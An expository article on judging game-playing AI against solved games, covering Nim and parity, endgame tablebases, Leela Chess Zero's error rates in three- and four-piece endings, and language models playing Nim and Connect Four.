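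Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays the best move in every position. In Nim, if the game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1, a program can become a champion by memorising a single move, taking the whole heap of 2. Every later move removes one heap, so the win is automatic. An expert must also play correctly with the heap of 2 and any number of heaps of 1, which requires knowing whether that number is odd or even.

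Each network trained and played on the same board, so the seven-heap result shows a failure to learn and is not evidence about generalisation to a new size. A test of generalisation would train a network on five heaps and test it on seven, with the same winning rule as the reference for both. The value network could be tested this way unchanged because it processes the heaps one at a time, but the policy network would need modification because its number of outputs is fixed to match the moves on its training board.

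### Parity and the control experiments

Each column of the binary sum is a parity, like a parity check in a block code. Zhou and Riis argue that neural networks struggle with parity because partial information is useless. We can usually guess who is ahead in chess with a few squares of the board covered. But if twenty places each hold one counter or none, and one is covered, we can't infer anything about who is winning from the other nineteen. A network that improves by finding partial patterns therefore has none to use. Self-play makes this worse because weak players often lose winning positions, which are then labelled as losses.

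Two control experiments support this explanation to different degrees. The first replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position and kept the rest of the training the same. On five heaps, the table chose the best move about 80 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network, so self-play and search can work when the program can memorise every position. In the second, each player owned some of the heaps and could take counters only from those. The network learned this game within ten rounds of training, but the best strategy there is always to take one counter, which is so simple that the network's success may have little to do with removing parity.

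Zhou and Riis describe the problem as a limit on what networks can represent. A later result suggests the difficulty is in finding the right weights. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a Nim network from the rules, without training. The network played correctly in all 511 positions of a small board.

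Giving the network the previous position may also help. According to Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, a network that sees only the current position stays near chance, while one that also sees the previous position can learn a local rule. The rule works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, because the new nim-sum then depends only on the heap that changed.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried showing the program earlier positions in Chomp, a game in which players bite pieces off a rectangular board and whoever is forced to take the poisoned corner loses. This did not help. On a 10 by 11 board, the program chose a winning move 46 per cent of the time with the earlier positions and 47 per cent without them.

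### How a computer builds an endgame table

Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but computers have solved its endings. An endgame table covers every legal arrangement of a given set of pieces, with either side to move. The computer works backwards from checkmate:

1. It marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
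3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture or a pawn promotion changes the set of pieces, so the computer has to solve the resulting endings first. The finished table gives the result of each position under best play and, in the version that Haque and colleagues used, the number of moves to checkmate. Complete tables cover up to seven pieces, including the kings. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) put the storage for seven pieces at more than a hundred terabytes. Free seven-piece tables later became available online, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

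### Leela Chess Zero against the tables

Haque and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on nine endings with three or four pieces. They used every position in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table shows the number of mistakes made by the strong version of the network, on its own and with a search of 400 simulations. Each side has a king in addition to the pieces listed.

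| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, network alone | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against king alone | 8,596 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| All nine endings | 20,687,264 | 47,586 | 714 |

On its own, the strong network was wrong in 0.23 per cent of positions, and search removed more than 98 per cent of those mistakes. A version from early in training was wrong in 10 per cent of positions without search and 0.8 per cent with it. Because the test covered every position, these rates have no sampling error. The program dates from 2021, and later versions may do better.

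Haque and colleagues analysed the ending of queen against rook in most detail. In that ending, the mistakes that remained after search were all in positions where checkmate was many moves away. The network alone also did worse at distances to checkmate that few positions share. This may be because such positions were rare in the training games, but Haque and colleagues did not count them. Only 3.4 per cent of the positions in this ending were draws, and the network's error rate on them was about 2 per cent, compared with 0.15 per cent on wins.

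Search can also replace a right move with a wrong one. In one ending with a pawn on each side, the policy network preferred the winning pawn move, but the value network slightly overrated a king move that only draws. With up to 1,600 simulations, the program chose the king move. After about 2,200 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 on, the program played it.

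### Which positions to test

Haque and colleagues gave every position the same weight, including many that hardly ever arise in a game. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* instead used positions from recorded games to study human mistakes. A player's average error rate in real games can be much higher or lower than the average over all legal positions. An opponent who knows the 714 remaining mistakes could try to steer the game towards them.

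Kong and colleagues tested the same programs in games and on positions reached by random moves. In Connect Four, an AlphaZero-style program chose a best move 78.5 per cent of the time in games against itself, but in only 33 of 56 random-move positions (59 per cent). In Chomp on the 10 by 11 board, a version with extra training on the solver's moves played 60 games without a mistake but was wrong in 6 of 35 random-move positions, so the games alone would have suggested that it played perfectly.

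A test of language models shows that the opponent also affects which positions arise. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), nine models played Nim from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, in a version where taking the last counter loses. The winning strategy for this version differs from that of ordinary Nim only near the end of the game. Against a perfect opponent, the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, played optimally. The six smaller models chose a best move 95.5 to 100 per cent of the time.

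This starting position is lost for whoever moves first. When a model moved second and played well, its perfect opponent always faced a lost position. All moves are equally bad there, so the opponent picked one at random. The model therefore only had to answer positions one move from a lost position. When the model moved first against an opponent that played at random, it often faced positions further from a lost one. GPT-5 mini chose a best move 99.3 per cent of the time against the perfect opponent, but lost 12 of 100 games to the random opponent. A random player is very unlikely to win that often unless the model makes mistakes.

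Rada and Lisý also disguised the rules without changing the game, for example by presenting tic-tac-toe as a contest to pick three numbers that add up to 15. The exact reference still applies because, as in the scaling test for regression, the effect on the right answer is known. Most models did about as well as before, but some got worse on particular versions. GPT-OSS's share of best moves fell from 90 to 78 per cent when the numbers had to add up to 30. Such tests help to separate knowledge of a familiar game from the ability to work out good moves, although the models often recognised tic-tac-toe anyway.

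### Slower wins

In chess, a player can keep a winning position on every move and still never win. A player with a king and queen can move them aimlessly without giving up the winning position, but after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. Under the definition Haque and colleagues used, such play contains no mistakes until the fifty-move rule applies. They leave open how often this would happen to Leela. Nim does not have this problem because every move removes counters, so the game must end.

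Counting every slower win as a mistake would be too strict, since a player who mates in twelve moves instead of ten has still won. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used scores faster wins higher, so they probably counted some harmless delays as mistakes in their 78.5 per cent figure. The error rates in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

A third option is to play the ending out and record the result. Garrido Merchán did this with networks whose weights a language model had written for two chess endings. The networks could recognise a checkmate in one move but could not plan the moves leading up to it. They succeeded 84.9 and 100 per cent of the time on positions with an immediate tactical solution, but only 0.57 and 9.13 per cent of the time in full play.

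### From solved endings to full games

Closeness to perfect play can be measured in certain endings but not in openings or middle games, where nobody knows the best moves (University of Alberta talk, 2024). Using endings to judge a whole chess program therefore assumes that its accuracy in endings carries over to the rest of the game. It may not, because a search with four pieces on the board can often reach positions where the result is clear, while a middle game has far more possible continuations. Zhou and Riis describe a position from a game between the chess programs Leela and Stockfish in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, even after searching more than a million positions.

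The three language models that played Nim perfectly lost all 30 of their Connect Four games against a tree search with 5,000 simulations per move, although they had won every game against a random player. A model can play Nim perfectly by applying a short formula, but Connect Four requires it to look ahead.

Skill in endgames probably still carries over to full games to some extent. The stronger of the two Leela networks was rated 3,062 in full self-play games, against 1,717 for the weaker one, and it also made far fewer endgame mistakes. But these two networks differ so much in strength that almost any chess test would rank them correctly. A more useful test would compare programs of similar strength and check whether the one with fewer endgame mistakes also wins more full games.
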